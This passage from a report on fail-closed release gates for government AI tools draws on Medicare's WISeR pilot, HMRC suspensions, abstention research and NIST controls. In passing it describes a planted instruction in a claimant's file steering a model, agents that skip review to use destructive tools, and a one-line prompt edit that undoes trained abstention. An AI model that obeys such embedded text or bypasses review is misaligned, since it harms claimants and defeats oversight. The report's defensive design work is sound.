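The US government has been testing asymmetric automation in Medicare, its health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in six states in January 2026, technology companies use AI to review requests for 13 kinds of treatment, such as spinal injections for pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers these treatments prone to fraud or misuse. A doctor can treat the patient without asking in advance, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

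CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets automatic approval as the aim wherever possible, but requires a human clinician to review any refusal, which "cannot be performed solely by technology". The model also excludes emergency services and any service that would pose a substantial risk to patients if delayed. This exclusion applies the second step of the procedure above to a whole programme.

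CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the companies three days to answer a request, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. However, it sets no outcome for a request still unanswered at the deadline. CMS can penalise the company, but the patient still has no answer, so a delay can have the same effect as a refusal that no clinician has reviewed.

There are also smaller gaps. A company can dismiss a request for a missing billing number without considering whether the patient needs the treatment. If a doctor treats a patient before getting approval and does not send the records within 45 days, Medicare's contractor denies the claim.

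Delays were common. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records of the model. EFF is a critic of WISeR, but many of its figures come from internal status reports, one of which mentions a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In Washington State, one university's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal injections earlier in the year, according to a senator's report cited in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. The chief executive of Humata Health, the company covering Oklahoma, told reporters that 88 per cent of requests with supporting clinical data get an "immediate yes". That figure excludes requests the system did not find well supported, which are the ones that would be delayed.

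It is less clear how much the clinicians' review protects patients. According to a newspaper article cited in EFF's lawsuit and reported by Healthcare Dive, the Texas pilot approved 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after human review. If that is right, human review changed a large share of the results. But critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that busy clinicians often defer to the AI. The companies also earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews. CMS does not pay them for refusals that patients overturn on appeal, and it cuts payments for poor quality, though by only 5 to 10 per cent according to EFF.

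Researchers who compared the six states with the rest of the country found that use of spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and use of the other services by 19.5 per cent over the first six months, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). One of the researchers, Hannah Neprash, said that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. These data would look the same whether the savings came from patients giving up or from stopping fraud.

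The HMRC case shows the risk of relying on a human step alone. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making and that staff suspended the payments manually, yet more than 14,000 families who appear to have been eligible lost their payments for a time. An asymmetric rule therefore needs to specify what the person must examine before acting, which in HMRC's case was the payroll record.

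### The case against withholding

When a system fails closed, it becomes unavailable. The most visible result is a backlog, but the agency also loses whatever good the system was doing. HMRC had expected the travel-data scheme to save about £128 million in its first year, but its estimate for the first rollout was £60 million. The National Audit Office attributes the lower figure to fewer completed enquiries, and HMRC had opened almost no new ones for four months. Even a gate that works well withholds good outputs, and in the invented agency most of the scores it stops are correct.

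People also find ways around a safeguard that is slow or awkward. HMRC managers did this when they moved the payroll check to the end because they lacked the staff to do it first. CBS News describes an Oklahoma rancher who may travel to Kansas for his injections to avoid WISeR, and a New Jersey patient who went to hospital for more expensive care before her approval came. A caseworker whose tool keeps withholding summaries might paste the file into a public chatbot, where the agency has no safeguards. A safeguard that people work around could leave them worse off than a slightly less careful one.

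These drawbacks are a good reason to avoid an all-or-nothing stop. An agency can often withhold only the part it doubts. Since April 2026, when one item in a request meets the rules and another does not, WISeR reviewers have had to approve the first and refuse only the second. When HMRC restarted its enquiries, it first left out all claimants from Northern Ireland, where the travel data were weakest. It then brought back those who had travelled somewhere other than Ireland, after finding that they were ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the UK. A partial stop works only if the agency knows everything the fault affects. In the invented agency, the doubled pay figures feed both the score and the written summary, so if the agency withheld only the score, the caseworker would still see the error in the summary.

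A simpler tool can also take over. HMRC's second payroll check was cruder than the first, but HMRC trained its temporary staff to run it by the end of October, and by mid-November it had led to 5,327 payments being restored automatically. Its mistakes tended to favour the claimant, as a fallback's should. It also used different data from the travel match, so a cancelled flight could not cause an error. The tool still needs its own fallback for the people it misses, who here included the self-employed.

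The backup also has to cover the part that fails. CMS requires WISeR companies to offer phone, fax and mail as alternatives to their technology. Those channels keep requests coming in when a website is down, but they don't speed up a stalled review.

A time limit helps most when missing it triggers a useful action. About a month before WISeR began, Innovaccer, the company covering Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready, according to records released by EFF. Automatic approval is a sensible safe state for patients waiting in pain, but it would be a poor rule for all the treatments on the list, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years and its inspector general suspected fraud. An agency could automatically approve late requests up to a certain cost and send the rest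 to a clinician with a fixed deadline.

Automatic approval also has to lead to treatment. In March, Ohio doctors were still complaining of weeks-long waits, and one reported cases that had gone more than a month and a half without a tracking number. Doctors need that number to bill for an approved treatment, and it comes from Medicare's claims system, which Innovaccer does not control.

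## Deciding when an output should be withheld

The safe state determines what happens when the agency doesn't trust an output. The agency also has to write down what triggers the gate to withhold one. Some triggers are yes-or-no checks on the input records or the output. Low confidence is a harder trigger to define because someone has to choose the threshold.

### Checks on the inputs

Missing and stale records are the easiest to catch. The agency lists every field the output depends on and the maximum age it will accept for each. In the invented benefits agency, the gate could withhold a score if the employer's pay return is missing, is more than 35 days old, or shows zero pay for someone who named an employer on the claim form. The last condition catches missing figures stored as zeros.

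This check belongs outside the model, since language models often answer without the facts they need. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. Some were ordinary maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted, so the right response was to abstain, for example by pointing out what was missing. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often made up the missing facts. Two of them abstained 24 per cent less on average than comparable models without the reasoning training, and they often gave a firm answer even when their written steps expressed doubt. Newer models may do better, but a program that looks for an empty field works the same way whichever model the agency uses.

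A record can also be wrong even when it is present and recent. The doubled pay figures in the hypothetical agency would pass the tests for both, and only a comparison with last month's income would catch them.

The next check detects inputs unlike the training data. The simplest version withholds a score if the claim contains a benefit code that never appeared in training, or an income higher than any in the training records. A fuller version measures how far a new claim is from the most similar past claims, and withholds the score if that distance is greater than it was for 99 per cent of past claims. In the invented agency, this rule would withhold about 20 scores a day even if new claims were no different from past ones.

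A system may score an unusual claim easily and still get a typical one wrong. If a new law changes what counts as income, new claims will look just like old ones, although the right answers have changed. Checking whether a case resembles the training data is even harder for language models, because an agency seldom has that data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough guide, arguing that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Facts about a small local employer are likely to be just as rare, so the model should take them from the case file.

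### Checks on the answer

A gate can also compare the output with a second, independent check and withhold it if the two disagree. If each check misses one wrong score in ten, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only one in a hundred. The second check adds nothing if both miss the same wrong scores, which can happen when they read the same payroll feed.

Running the same model several times is a cheaper substitute for an independent check. It catches some inventions, as when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. But when they asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, so a majority vote would have settled on a wrong number. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can also reproduce common misconceptions. Repeated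 runs are less likely to catch these, because a misconception tends to come out the same way each time. The official who uses the output is also an independent check, and a dispute from staff can be a trigger for withholding it.

When a summary or draft cites sources, the gate can check them in two steps. First, it looks up each source in the case file or a database of statutes to confirm that it exists. Asking a language model whether the source exists is a poor substitute. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about invented terms and entities. They made up an answer 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what the thing meant, and 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed. Overall rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3. Models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of the low rates may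 reflect a general reluctance to answer.

The second step is to check that the source supports the claim. If a summary gives a figure for pay in March, a program can read the March return and compare them. For a claim in prose, a person or another model has to read the passage, and either can misjudge it. Even a perfect citation check would pass a claim whose source is wrong, or a summary that leaves out the one letter in the file explaining the extra income.

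### How sure is sure enough

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an item. The cost version of his rule carries over directly to a release gate. Let *e* be the probability that an output is wrong, *C* the cost when an official relies on a wrong one, and *R* the cost of a human review without it. Releasing the output costs *eC* on average, and withholding it costs *R*. The gate should therefore withhold when

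*eC* > *R*, or equivalently *e* > *R* / *C*.

This assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers err with probability *r*, and their errors cost as much as the system's, withholding costs *R* + *rC*. The gate should then withhold when

*eC* > *R* + *rC*, or *e* > *R* / *C* + *r*.

Suppose that in the invented agency a wrong score costs $400 and a review costs $30. Of the day's 2,000 claims, 1,400 have a 2 per cent chance of a wrong score, 400 have a 10 per cent chance and 200 have a 30 per cent chance. (These invented figures are harsher than the 20 wrong scores a day in the earlier example. Here the expected number is 128.)

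With perfect review the threshold is 30/400, or 7.5 per cent, and the gate withholds the 600 claims in the two riskier groups. If reviewers are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 12.5 per cent and the gate withholds only the riskiest 200. A claim in the middle group then costs $40 to release but $50 to withhold ($30 for the review and $20 for the reviewer's possible mistake).

| Scores withheld | Error rate of released scores | Review hours | Expected daily cost, perfect review | Expected daily cost, *r* = 5% |
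|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 0 | $51,200 | $51,200 |
| 200 | 3.8% | 100 | $33,200 | $37,200 |
| 600 | 2.0% | 300 | $29,200 | $41,200 |

The review hours assume 30 minutes a case. A team with 180 hours a day can review 360 claims, so withholding 600 a day would leave 240 unreviewed on the first day and 1,200 by the end of the working week. Withholding 200 would leave 80 hours free each day. Whether the staff should spend those hours on the middle group depends on what else they could be doing. If each review costs the full $30, the agency loses $10 on it, but if the staff would otherwise be idle, their time costs nothing extra and the review is worth doing.

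The formula also shows that even if review were free, withholding would reduce costs only where the system is wrong more often than the reviewer. And *r* is unlikely to be the same for every claim, because a claim that the model gets wrong may also be hard for a person to judge. If reviewers were wrong on a quarter of the riskiest 200, each review would cost $130, compared with $120 for releasing the score. It would then be better to get more evidence, such as a payslip, before anyone decides.

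The cost *C* also depends on the type of error. If a false flag cost $800 and a missed overpayment $200, the thresholds with *r* at 5 per cent would be 8.75 per cent for flags and 20 per cent for all-clears. The rule also assumes that caseworkers rely on whatever the gate releases. If they caught half of the wrong scores themselves, the 12.5 per cent threshold could rise to 25 per cent. An agency should raise the threshold for this reason only after measuring what share of errors its staff catch, since automation bias may make that share much smaller than expected.

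### Estimating the chance of error

Chow's rule works only if *e* is about right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* tests rejection rules on remote-sensing images and shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Nobody can observe *e* for a single claim, but an agency can check calibration across many claims. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 10 per cent of the scores given a 10 per cent chance of error turn out to be wrong. A model's own confidence figures are often poorly calibrated. Engineers can correct them by taking claims with known outcomes that were not in the training data, sorting them by the model's confidence, and counting the errors in each band.

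This can take hundreds of checked claims. If the true error rate in a band is 10 per cent, a sample of 100 claims could easily show anything from 4 to 16 per cent, which is too wide a range to tell whether the band is above or below the 12.5 per cent threshold. Narrowing the margin to 2.5 points either way takes about 550 claims. A calibrated figure is an average, so a band at 10 per cent might combine error rates of 2 per cent for employees and 40 per cent for self-employed people. A low-confidence trigger also cannot catch mistakes made with high confidence. In the invented example, about 28 wrong scores a day come from the safest group and reach caseworkers under every policy in the table.

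Withholding the least certain outputs is called selective prediction. It is measured by coverage, which is the share of cases that get an output, and by the error rate among those cases. The invented tool has an error rate of 6.4 per cent at full coverage, 3.8 per cent at 90 per cent coverage and 2 per cent at 70 per cent coverage. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore means little without the corresponding coverage. The agency should also compare coverage between groups, because people with irregular incomes may get fewer scores and wait longer for a decision.

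Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without requiring the model's probabilities to be correct. It works as follows.

1. Take *n* past cases with known outcomes, none of them from the training data. Give each a strangeness score, which is higher the less likely the model considered the true outcome.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and sort the strangeness scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 past claims and α at 10 per cent, it is the 90th.
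3. For a new case, keep every possible outcome whose strangeness is no higher than the cutoff.

In the invented agency, the result could be "overpaid", "not overpaid", both or neither. The gate would release an output only when exactly one outcome remained. The set of remaining outcomes is guaranteed to contain the true one at least 90 per cent of the time.

The guarantee holds only if new and old cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A change in benefit rates breaks this condition, as does calibrating only on claims that investigators chose to pursue.

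The guarantee also applies to all cases together, including those the gate withholds. Suppose the method misses the true outcome in 100 of 1,000 claims, as a 10 per cent miss rate allows, and 400 claims keep both outcomes. Those 400 sets must include the true outcome, so all 100 misses fall among the other 600 claims. If each of the 600 has a single outcome, the gate releases them all and nearly 17 per cent are wrong, which is above the agency's threshold even though the guarantee has held.

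### Whether language models abstain when they should

A simpler approach would be to tell a language model to answer only when it is sure enough. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only raise the score. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

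They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The deduction is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 3 points at *t* = 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the preprint). This scoring applies Chow's rule to an exam. The invented agency's threshold of 12.5 per cent error corresponds to *t* = 0.875 and a deduction of 7 points.

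Telling models what confidence threshold to apply has not worked well so far. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four small open models, each at three stages of training, on 500 factual questions. With the threshold *t* at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The option to abstain changed the models' behaviour, but the required level of confidence had almost no effect. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence to an agency that a supplier's system is cautious.

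Larger models respond more to the threshold, but still not as instructed. Moon reports that when Kalai and colleagues later tried their rule on four frontier models, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 each scored worse than if it had refused every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence predicts abstention in the Gemma 27B model. Over 1,000 trials without a stated threshold, Gemma tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below 38.6 per cent, while the invented agency would need it to abstain below 87.5 per cent. When the researchers stated a threshold, Gemma gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

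The information needed to make a better decision about withholding an output is often available. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it cannot. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that models hardly changed how often they abstained as the stated penalty for errors rose. When penalties were high, applying a cutoff afterwards to the models' reported confidence gave better results.

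Moon tried a similar approach by asking each model whether its own answer was true, recalibrating the probability it gave, and applying the threshold with separate code. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.9, the share of questions answered fell from 46 to 17 and then 4 per cent, while accuracy on those questions rose from 71 to 82 and then 89 per cent. The external threshold was clearly better than the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 was too small to show which was better.

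The recalibration used answers to the same kind of question. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the threshold of 0.75 to another set, the results were worse than refusing everything. For one model, a threshold based on 100 labelled questions also did worse than refusing everything, while one based on 200 did better. An agency would therefore need checked examples from its own cases, and new ones whenever those cases change.

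A model trained to abstain may stop doing so when its prompt changes. Moon trained a model to follow stated thresholds for abstaining, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1 per cent of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share answered to at least 93 per cent. Someone in an agency could make such an edit just to shorten summaries.

Reported confidence is also an imperfect signal. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemma 3's confidence on one set of factual questions had almost no relation to whether it was right (a partial eta squared of 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1) and a much stronger relation to whether it chose to answer (0.351). Abstention still carried some information, since in all sixteen comparisons the models abstained more often on questions they had previously got wrong.

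*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports much better results. It combined an instruction to abstain with a separate check, which cut made-up answers to between 0 and 4 per cent in three older OpenAI models. But the instruction alone cut them to zero in two of the three. In one of the paper's two tests, abstaining was the right response to all 100 questions, so a system that refused everything would have got a perfect score.

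Most of these experiments use short factual questions, and many of the models are small or old, so the results do not show how a current frontier model would behave on a benefits file. They still give an agency good reason to keep the threshold in the gate, where staff can test it and prompt changes cannot alter it.

### Triggers for the whole system

A fault that affects many outputs may not be noticeable in any single output. In *Mission-Critical AI*, an opinion article for the IEEE Computer Society, Sardana (2026) warns that a model can keep running while becoming steadily more wrong. He recommends monitoring for drift in the data and shifts in the model's confidence.

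Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs, or how the two relate to the truth. Changes in inputs and outputs are easy to measure because nobody has to know the right answers. Suppose that 100 of the invented tool's 2,000 daily scores are normally above 80. If claims are independent, chance alone would typically move that count by about 10 either way, so a day with 150 such scores should make the gate suspend the system until someone finds the reason. A sudden rise in missing fields or withheld scores can also trigger a suspension.

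Some alarms will have harmless causes, such as a seasonal rise in claims. The agency can miss slow drift if it compares each week only with the week before, so it should also keep a fixed baseline. The doubled pay figures would hardly show in the daily totals if they affected only ten claims. If the rules on income change but the claims look the same, the inputs and scores may not change at all.

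Detecting that last kind of drift requires the right answers, which an agency can get by random audit. Staff pick released scores at random, decide each case from the file without seeing the score, and then compare. If a share *p* of released scores is wrong, the chance that *n* checks include at least one wrong score is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 3 per cent of scores are wrong, checking 100 a day gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error that day. At 30 minutes each, the checks take 50 hours, which fits within the 80 hours left over when the gate withholds 200 scores. The sample has to be random, because staff who check only suspicious scores will learn little about wrong scores that the system gave with high confidence.

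A single error is a poor reason to stop the system, however. Even at an error rate of 1 per cent, 100 daily checks would find at least one error on 63 per cent of days. The agency needs to set a number of errors at which it stops the system. If its normal error rate is 3 per cent, a limit of eight errors in a day's 100 checks would cause a false alarm on about one day in a hundred. But if the error rate doubled to 6 per cent, the audit would reach that limit on only about one day in four. Over a five-day week, a limit of 25 errors in 500 checks would also have about a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, but an 85 per cent chance of catching the doubled rate. The agency could use both limits, the daily one for sudden failures and the weekly one for slower ones.

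Audits can miss faults too. If auditors recognise only half of the wrong scores they see, the 95 per cent chance falls to 78 per cent. They also check scores that caseworkers already have, so some of the harm may be done before the count reaches the limit. Faults confined to a few cases are the hardest to find. If the doubled pay figures affected ten of the 2,000 claims, and the gate had released all ten, 100 random checks would have only about a 40 per cent chance of including any of them. An update like the one that caused the doubling should therefore be followed the next morning by extra checks on claims that use the data it changed.

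## Building the gate that withholds outputs

Once an agency has chosen its triggers, it needs a component that acts on them. The easiest method is to add a rule to the model's prompt, such as "Do not give a score if the pay return is missing." But the model processes this rule as more text and may not follow it, and the output reaches the caseworker either way. Such rules are also easy to undo. In Moon's experiment, adding a line that asked for short replies was enough to make a trained model stop abstaining. A letter in a claimant's file could also contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction.

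*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) makes the same criticism of popular software that runs teams of AI agents. The software can assign one agent to review another's work, but nothing stops an agent from skipping the review and using a destructive tool directly.

A gate works only if it controls the only route from the model to the official. In the invented benefits agency, the model could write each score to a holding table that caseworkers cannot open. The gate, a separate program with its own account, checks the scores and copies those that pass to a second table, the only one the caseworker's screen can read. If the gate crashes, scores pile up in the holding table and nobody sees them. The access rights alone make the system fail closed, so no code has to run at the moment of failure.

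*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no request can bypass its gate for robots. The proof is short because it assumes a single route from the software that plans actions to the machinery that carries them out. That assumption is hard to meet in an agency, where a supplier's test console or an administrator's database account can be a second route. Even a gate that checks every request can approve actions it should block. In 1,000 simulated trials, this one let through 17 of 507 unauthorised actions, including some that the rules allowed in general but not in that setting.

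### Four states

A gate needs more settings than on and off because a fault may affect only one function and engineers need to test a repair before caseworkers rely on it.

| State | What the gate releases | What puts it in this state | What the caseworker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Every output that passes all its checks | A person approves the return to service | A score and summary, or a notice that the gate has withheld them |
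| Restricted | Outputs that the fault does not affect | A trigger for one function or group of cases, or a person | The usual outputs for some claims, and for the rest a notice of what is switched off and since when |
| Suspended | Nothing | A trigger for the whole system, a failure of the gate's own checks, or a system stop | A banner with the time of the suspension and an instruction to decide from the file |
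| Recovery | Test outputs, to reviewers only | A person, once engineers have a repair or an earlier version ready | The same banner, with the time of the next update |

Software may restrict the gate's outputs, but only a person the agency has named in advance may allow it to release more. The gate can therefore go from normal to restricted or suspended by itself, and from recovery back to suspended if a test fails. It cannot go from suspended to normal without passing through recovery, and a restricted function must pass the same tests before it is restored. If the gate restarts and cannot read its last state, it should start suspended, so that a reboot cannot return the tool to service.

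Pan and Hou's system, AgentRunner, has a similar one-way rule. It gives each task one of three levels of scrutiny and can raise the level automatically, but the agent doing the work cannot lower it. The agent that coordinates the task can lower it, but that agent also relies on a language model's judgement, and Pan and Hou report that about 3.4 per cent of tasks start at the wrong level. A public body would do better to reserve the power to lower the level for an official.

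The gate also has to keep a withheld output distinct from a finding of no concern, both in the database and on the screen. If the database stores a missing score as zero, a work queue sorted by risk will put that claim at the bottom, alongside the lowest-risk claims. The agency should record "withheld" in a separate field and list those claims separately. A low score should appear with the time of its checks, so that a caseworker can tell it from a blank.

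The wording of the notice also matters. In the invented agency, about three-quarters of the scores the gate withholds are correct, and a withheld score does not count against the claimant. But a caseworker who reads "income doubled in a month" may well treat the notice as evidence against the claimant. The wording "Possible error in the pay data: compare the pay return with a payslip" gives the caseworker the same information and an instruction to check the record.

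### When the checks themselves fail

The rules usually run in a policy engine, a program that receives facts about an output and returns a pass or fail. If the engine crashes, it returns nothing, and a gate that requires a pass withholds the output. But an engine can also restart with an empty rule file and pass every output because there are no rules to break. The gate should therefore accept a pass only if the engine used the current version of the rules.

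NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes a "deny-all, permit-by-exception" policy, control CM-7(5), for deciding which programs may run on a computer.

Slow checks need a deadline. The invented tool produces a score about every 14 seconds, so its gate could allow a check five seconds, retry it once and then withhold the score if the check still hasn't passed. The gate should ignore a pass that arrives after the deadline. By then the caseworker has seen the notice and may have decided the claim from the file, so a late score would only raise doubts about that decision.

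The gate should release a score only after the storage system confirms that it has saved the lineage record, because staff could not find an unrecorded score in a recall. If the power fails between those steps, the agency has a harmless record of a score that nobody received. If the gate released the score first, a power failure or a full disk could leave a score in use with no record of it. The drawback of waiting for confirmation is that a logging failure can stop the whole tool, so the log needs spare capacity and an alarm that sounds well before the disk is full.

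A full review queue is a harder problem because it comes from a shortage of reviewers. Reviewers in the invented agency can handle 360 withheld claims a day. If a bad data feed made the gate withhold 600, the agency should not release the oldest scores unreviewed, though someone would soon suggest it, because waiting has not made them more reliable. A better rule is to switch off scoring for the affected group when the queue reaches, say, 300 claims, and send those claims to caseworkers as ordinary files without scores. This does not reduce the work, but it means nobody waits for a score that may never come.

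### Permission that expires

The gate also needs a watchdog, a separate program that notices if the gate crashes. Qin and colleagues designed their gate so that all actions halt if it crashes, but they left the watchdog to future work. If a watchdog works by sending a stop command, it cannot do so once it has crashed too.

The gate may release outputs only while it holds a permission from a separate monitor, and each permission expires after 60 seconds. If the monitor crashes or the network fails, the permission isn't renewed and the gate stops releasing outputs within a minute. A hypothetical tool that produces 2,000 scores in 480 minutes could still release about four scores in that time.

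That figure assumes that the monitor notices the fault at once. If the tool issues *r* outputs a minute, the monitor takes *d* minutes to detect a fault, and each permission lasts *L* minutes, the number of outputs released after the fault starts is at most about

*r*(*d* + *L*).

If the fault took half an hour to detect, the hypothetical agency would release about 129 scores, only four of them because of how long the permission lasts. Detecting the fault ten minutes sooner would prevent the release of more than 40 scores, compared with two if the permission were shortened to 30 seconds.

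Short permissions also cause false stops. Suppose one renewal message in a hundred goes missing at random. If the monitor tries to renew only once a minute, permission would lapse about five times per working day. If it tries every 25 seconds, permission would lapse only after two losses in a row, or about once every nine working days. The agency could let the gate hold scores during a lapse of up to two minutes and check them again when permission returns. After a longer lapse, the gate should enter the suspended state and wait for a person.

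A monitor can also keep renewing permission after the checks have stopped working, if the part that sends renewals runs separately from the part that tests the gate. Each renewal should therefore follow a real test. The monitor could submit a dummy claim with no pay return and renew only if the gate withholds the score. The dummy claim needs a label that keeps it off caseworkers' screens if the gate fails to withhold its score. The gate should time the permission with a clock that nobody can set back, since setting back an ordinary clock would extend the permission.

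### A simple component in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Qin and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their approach, keeps a machine running when its main software cannot be trusted. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify fully, with a simpler one that performs less well but that engineers have verified keeps the machine within safe limits. A switch monitors the machine and hands control to the simpler controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it.

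For a benefits tool, the simple component could be a short program that shows the caseworker the income on the claim form, the income on the employer's return for the same month, and the difference. It gives no score, and a tester can check every step by hand. It has to read the employer's original return with separate code, or it would show the same doubled income as the tool. For written summaries, the simple component could be a dated list of the documents in the file.

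The analogy with machines is imperfect. A Simplex switch can use a machine's measured speed and position to calculate how close the machine is to danger. Nobody can measure how close a score is to being wrong, so the gate can switch only when a trigger fires, and some wrong scores will get out first. Verification is also weaker. Engineers can show that a controller keeps a machine stable, but a tester can show only that the backup subtracts correctly. The caseworker still has to judge whether a difference in income means an overpayment.

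### Two gates from 2026

AgentRunner runs on a commercial platform for managing chains with many branches, where agents do jobs such as changing schedules. Every action goes through a gateway that checks its format, the user's permissions, the brand and location it would affect, its risk, and whether it repeats an earlier action. If the risk is medium or high, the gateway holds the action as "pending approval" until a person confirms it.

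The system saves this status in a permanent record and rebuilds itself only from that record after a restart. A reboot would erase a status held only in memory, and the action might then run or disappear, depending on the code. In the invented agency, a score withheld on Monday would still be waiting on Tuesday after an overnight restart. Pan and Hou show a screenshot of the pending status in use but report no test of restarting the system with approvals waiting.

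AgentRunner was tested on 537 real tasks from its developers' own platform. Only 0.5 per cent of high-risk operations ran without review, compared with 12.8 per cent for a single agent with no such controls. Without the reviewing agent, the figure rose to 6.3 per cent. But removing a reviewer raises the number of unreviewed operations almost by definition, so the comparison does not show whether the reviews were any good.

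The published design can also let through actions and results that failed its checks. If the reviewing agent rejects an action with a stated confidence below 0.6, the rejection becomes a warning and doesn't block the action. The experiments on models' reported confidence give little reason to trust such a cutoff. Trusted users can also release a blocked action with one click. The algorithm fails closed when the review rounds run out without approval, returning "blocked". But when its later attempts to verify and repair the result run out, it returns the last result even if that result never passed verification.

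Qin and colleagues tested their gate on a simulated robot arm in a space shared with people. The software requested medium- and high-risk actions, some with human approval and some without. The gate blocked all the unapproved high-risk requests. When they removed the approval step, all of those requests went ahead.

The researchers generated the approvals in this test at random, with no person deciding. They say the experiment evaluates the mechanism and leave human judgement to a future study. A random approver is as likely to permit a dangerous action as a harmless one, and the gate would let either through. The result shows that the code reads the approval signal correctly, which any gate must do. In the invented agency, the duty manager approved the release of the wrong score of 87, and a gate that released it would still pass this test.

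Their monitor's detection rate has a similar limit, because the researchers programmed in an average detection chance of 60 per cent and the monitor caught 61.3 per cent of violations that occurred after an action had started. The speed figures are more useful to an agency. The gate's checks took less than a millionth of a second in simulation, and the researchers expect messages between programs to add up to about half a thousandth of a second on a real robot. An agency's checks would take longer because they have to fetch records, but an official reading a file would hardly notice a delay of several seconds.

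### Controls an agency can cite

US federal agencies already choose security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and four of them suit a release gate. SC-24, fail in known state, is a sentence with blanks for the organisation to fill in. As myctrl.tools' *SC-24 Fail In Known State* reproduces it, the organisation lists the failures and components it has in mind, the state the system must fail to, and the information it must preserve. The invented agency could write:

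If the policy engine, log storage or monitor fails, the gate enters the suspended state and preserves the list of withheld claims, the version of the rules and the lineage record.

The explanatory text in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* mentions injury to people and destruction of property. A false debt is neither, so the agency should name false debts as a harm in its own documents.

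Judging by their titles, the other three controls each match a part of the design. SC-7(18), fail secure, is a boundary-protection control and matches the gate's position as the only route to the official. SI-17, fail-safe procedures, matches the agency's instructions for each kind of failure, including whom to alert, and CP-12, safe mode, matches the restricted state.

NIST wrote these controls for information systems in general and is now preparing overlays, which select and adapt controls for particular kinds of system. In January 2026, it issued a discussion draft for predictive AI (NIST, 2026), the category that would include an overpayment score. The proposed controls include SI-17 and output filtering, but not SC-24, SC-7(18) or CP-12. NIST describes the list as incomplete, so these three may still be added. NIST also assumes that an agency has already applied the standard set of controls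 for moderate-impact systems. SC-24 belongs to the high-impact set, so an agency relying on the current draft could miss the control closest to what a gate does.

The draft may have some of the gaps because NIST starts from a list of known attacks on AI and looks for controls against each. A payroll update that accidentally doubles someone's income involves no attacker. NIST's separate plans for incident response do cover such cases. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering guidance on malfunctions and unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs.

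The overlays are late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment in early fiscal year 2026, then postponed it to the end of June in its January document. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the latest overlay text after an update on 20 October. That update mainly changed the project's name, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its list of attacks, which is open for comment until 18 December and may change the choice of controls again. An agency building a gate now should cite the four general controls rather than wait for the overlays.

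### Ways around the gate

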